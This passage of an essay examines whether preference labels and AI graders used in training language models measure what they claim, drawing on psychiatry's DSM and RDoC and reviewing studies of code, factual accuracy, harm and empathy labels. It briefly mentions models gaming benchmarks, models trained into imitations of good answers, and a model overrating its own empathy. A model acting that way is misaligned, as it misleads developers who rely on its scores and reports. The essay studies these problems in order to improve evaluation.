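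Most preference datasets can't support this test. Ghafouri and colleagues note that it requires information about the annotators and several questions about each construct, while a typical dataset records only which answer the annotator preferred. Developers could instead interview some annotators about what they took "helpful" to mean.

AI graders need their own test of invariance. In Sachdeva and Boudol's study, all nine models were more likely to rate comments about Muslims as hateful than the human scale predicted, and they were generally less likely to do so for comments about gay people. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which presents a method for deciding whether an AI judge can replace annotators, warns that a judge can pass when researchers pool all the annotators and still fail to match a smaller group, so it proposes testing each group separately. A stricter version of the test also fails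 any judge that makes the labels noticeably more consistent than people's own, because such a judge hides real variation.

Testing whether answers stay the same over time and across wordings can expose those with no settled opinion behind them, as when one person gave the same greeting three very different scores. A stable label does measure something, but it may not be what the label was meant to measure. Annotators can also change their standards gradually over a long project, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests using calibration tasks and regular audits to catch this. AI graders can be unstable too. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the ten questions, four of the nine models became significantly less likely to identify hate. For the most affected model, a 50 per cent chance of choosing the higher of two neighbouring answers would fall to about 35 per cent.

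The remaining test is to change only the construct and see whether the label changes. A researcher could replace one true sentence in an answer with a false one of the same length and tone, then ask new annotators to rate the answer's accuracy. This test comes closest to Borsboom and colleagues' definition of validity, because it shows whether the construct affects the label. But it is hard to change only one thing, since a warmer answer is often longer too. And even if annotators notice obvious errors, they may not notice subtle ones.

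The two raters who judge answers by length would pass the tests of stability and shared meaning, and perhaps an outcome test too. But they would fail if someone padded an answer, or made one worse without changing its length. These two experiments are probably the best ones to run first on labels that will guide training.

### Code, facts, harm and empathy

Researchers have run some of these tests on four common kinds of label, but large gaps remain:

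| Label | Tests in published studies | Largest gap in those studies |
|---|---|---|
| Code passes hidden tests | Running the code; comparing people's verdicts with a full set of tests | Whether the program does its job in use |
| Factual accuracy | Comparison with careful checks; changes of tone | Whether different groups apply the same standard |
| Harmfulness | Changes of wording; comparisons between groups of raters | Whether anyone comes to harm |
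| Empathy | Agreement between raters; comparison of answers to different groups of patients | Whether people feel understood and fare better |

Hidden tests are checks that the model can't see while it writes a program. No annotator is involved, and two runs of the same tests will normally give the same result. But the label can still be invalid, because passing the tests is only evidence that the program is correct. Sachdeva and Boudol give the example of a software benchmark, which would not measure engineering ability if models could game it or its tasks were too simple. In the study by Wen and colleagues, one program passed every test people tried but only about a quarter of the full set. Programmers can easily change a program's correctness alone by deliberately inserting a bug, then see whether the tests catch it. If they do, the tests can detect that kind of bug, but they may still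 miss security holes, and they can't show whether the customer wanted the program.

Facts also provide an outside standard, although checking them takes more work than running code. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers fell short of that standard, missing more errors when an answer sounded assertive. Giving them sources and time to check might have helped. Some disagreements about accuracy come from an ambiguous question, such as when Malaysia became independent, so a label that allows only one correct answer can itself be wrong.

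Harmfulness is harder to test because the word can refer to a text that is offensive, breaks a social rule or makes an injury more likely. Published agreement figures can also make these labels look better than they are. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a language model's harm scores for mental health conversations with the judgments of two annotators. It reports "strong alignment", with 87 per cent agreement with one annotator and 80 per cent with the other, but the kappas were only 0.33 and 0.39. The figures imply that the first annotator judged 82 of 91 conversations harmful, and that the model agreed with this annotator on only 4 of the other 9. A model that called every conversation harmful would have agreed with the same annotator 90 per cent of the time.

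The PluriHarms ratings offer some evidence that harm labels reflect how harmful a prompt is. On the four pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues thought should differ, annotators rated the worse prompt more than 15 points lower in only 31 of 392 cases. Other studies have found differences between groups of raters. For example, *Annotators with Attitudes*, by Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, examines how annotators' identities and beliefs affect their ratings of toxic language.

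None of these studies measured actual harm, and it would be unethical to do so by giving people dangerous instructions and recording the injuries. In some areas researchers can test harm indirectly, such as by running attack code on an isolated computer to see whether it works. For replies to people in distress, they could follow up with volunteers or study past incidents. Until they do, a harm label mainly measures what raters think is harmful.

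For empathy, it isn't obvious what the outside standard would be. Annotators see only a chatbot's text, so "empathic" has to refer to something in the wording or to the effect on the reader, and a developer should decide which. In *The Biased Oracle* (2025), four members of a research team rated GPT-4o's answers to patients from different groups, and scored answers to African women as less emotionally empathic than answers to European women. The model may have written colder answers to African women, or the raters may have applied a different standard. Showing raters the same answer with a different description of the patient would help to separate the two explanations.

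The study found that the model may rate the empathy of its own answers more highly than people do, so it is also doubtful whether human and model ratings agree. If empathy means the effect on the reader, the most valuable test still to be done is asking the people who receive the answers whether they feel understood. If the aim is to help those people, researchers also need to know how they fare afterwards, because a person can feel understood by a chatbot that agrees with a delusion.

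### What an RDoC for preference labels might look like

RDoC researchers started with functions such as fear and reward learning instead of diagnoses, and measured each in several ways. Researchers studying preference labels could similarly start with specific things an answer can do for someone, such as correct a false belief, give enough detail to finish a task or make a distressed person more willing to seek help, instead of asking which answer is better overall. They would measure each with annotators' ratings, a quiz for readers, records of what users did next and a follow-up some weeks later. They would include answers that annotators disliked, because studying only the winning answers can't show what the annotators overlooked. They would then merge, split or drop constructs to fit the results, and might stop using "helpfulness" as a construct.

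Tahseen's proposal for mental health is closer to DSM-III. Clinicians would help to write a labelling scheme for when annotators should prefer an answer that challenges a person's distorted account over one that affirms it. Tahseen suggests publishing the scheme with figures for agreement between raters, and comparing models before and after training on the new labels. This could be an improvement, since crowdworkers may not recognise mania or a delusion. But a model could follow the scheme perfectly without making any patient better off, and Tahseen accepts that the benefit has not been tested.

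RDoC's record suggests that progress would be slow. Experts still chose its constructs, many of its tasks measured individuals poorly, and it has not changed ordinary care. Researchers who study preference labels would also have to choose which outcomes to count, and a quiz or follow-up survey might be less repeatable than the ratings it was meant to check.

The outcomes may also conflict. *On Validators for Psychiatric Categories* (Solomon, 2022) notes that committees of experts combine the evidence from psychiatry's validators. *Psychiatric Diagnosis and the Endgame of Validity* adds that the DSM's steering committee lists 11 validators and gives several of them high priority without a published justification. Solomon favors openly weighing reliability, usefulness and the avoidance of harm. Developers would need to weigh their outcomes in a similar way if the explanations that taught people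 the most were not the ones people were glad to have received.

In other respects, AI developers have a better chance than RDoC of testing whether their labels measure something real. A developer can change one sentence in an answer and have people label it again the same afternoon, whereas researchers can't slightly alter a patient's illness and repeat the interview. Developers can also randomly assign different answers to users and often learn within minutes whether the code ran or the user had to ask again.

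Training changes the answers models give, so a measure that identified good explanations last year may identify imitations of them once models have been trained to score well on it. Researchers would therefore have to keep some outcomes out of training and repeat the tests on each new model. The tests would probably work best for code and practical tasks, where results come quickly, and worst for advice about grief or politics, where a good result may take years to appear and people may disagree about what counts as one.
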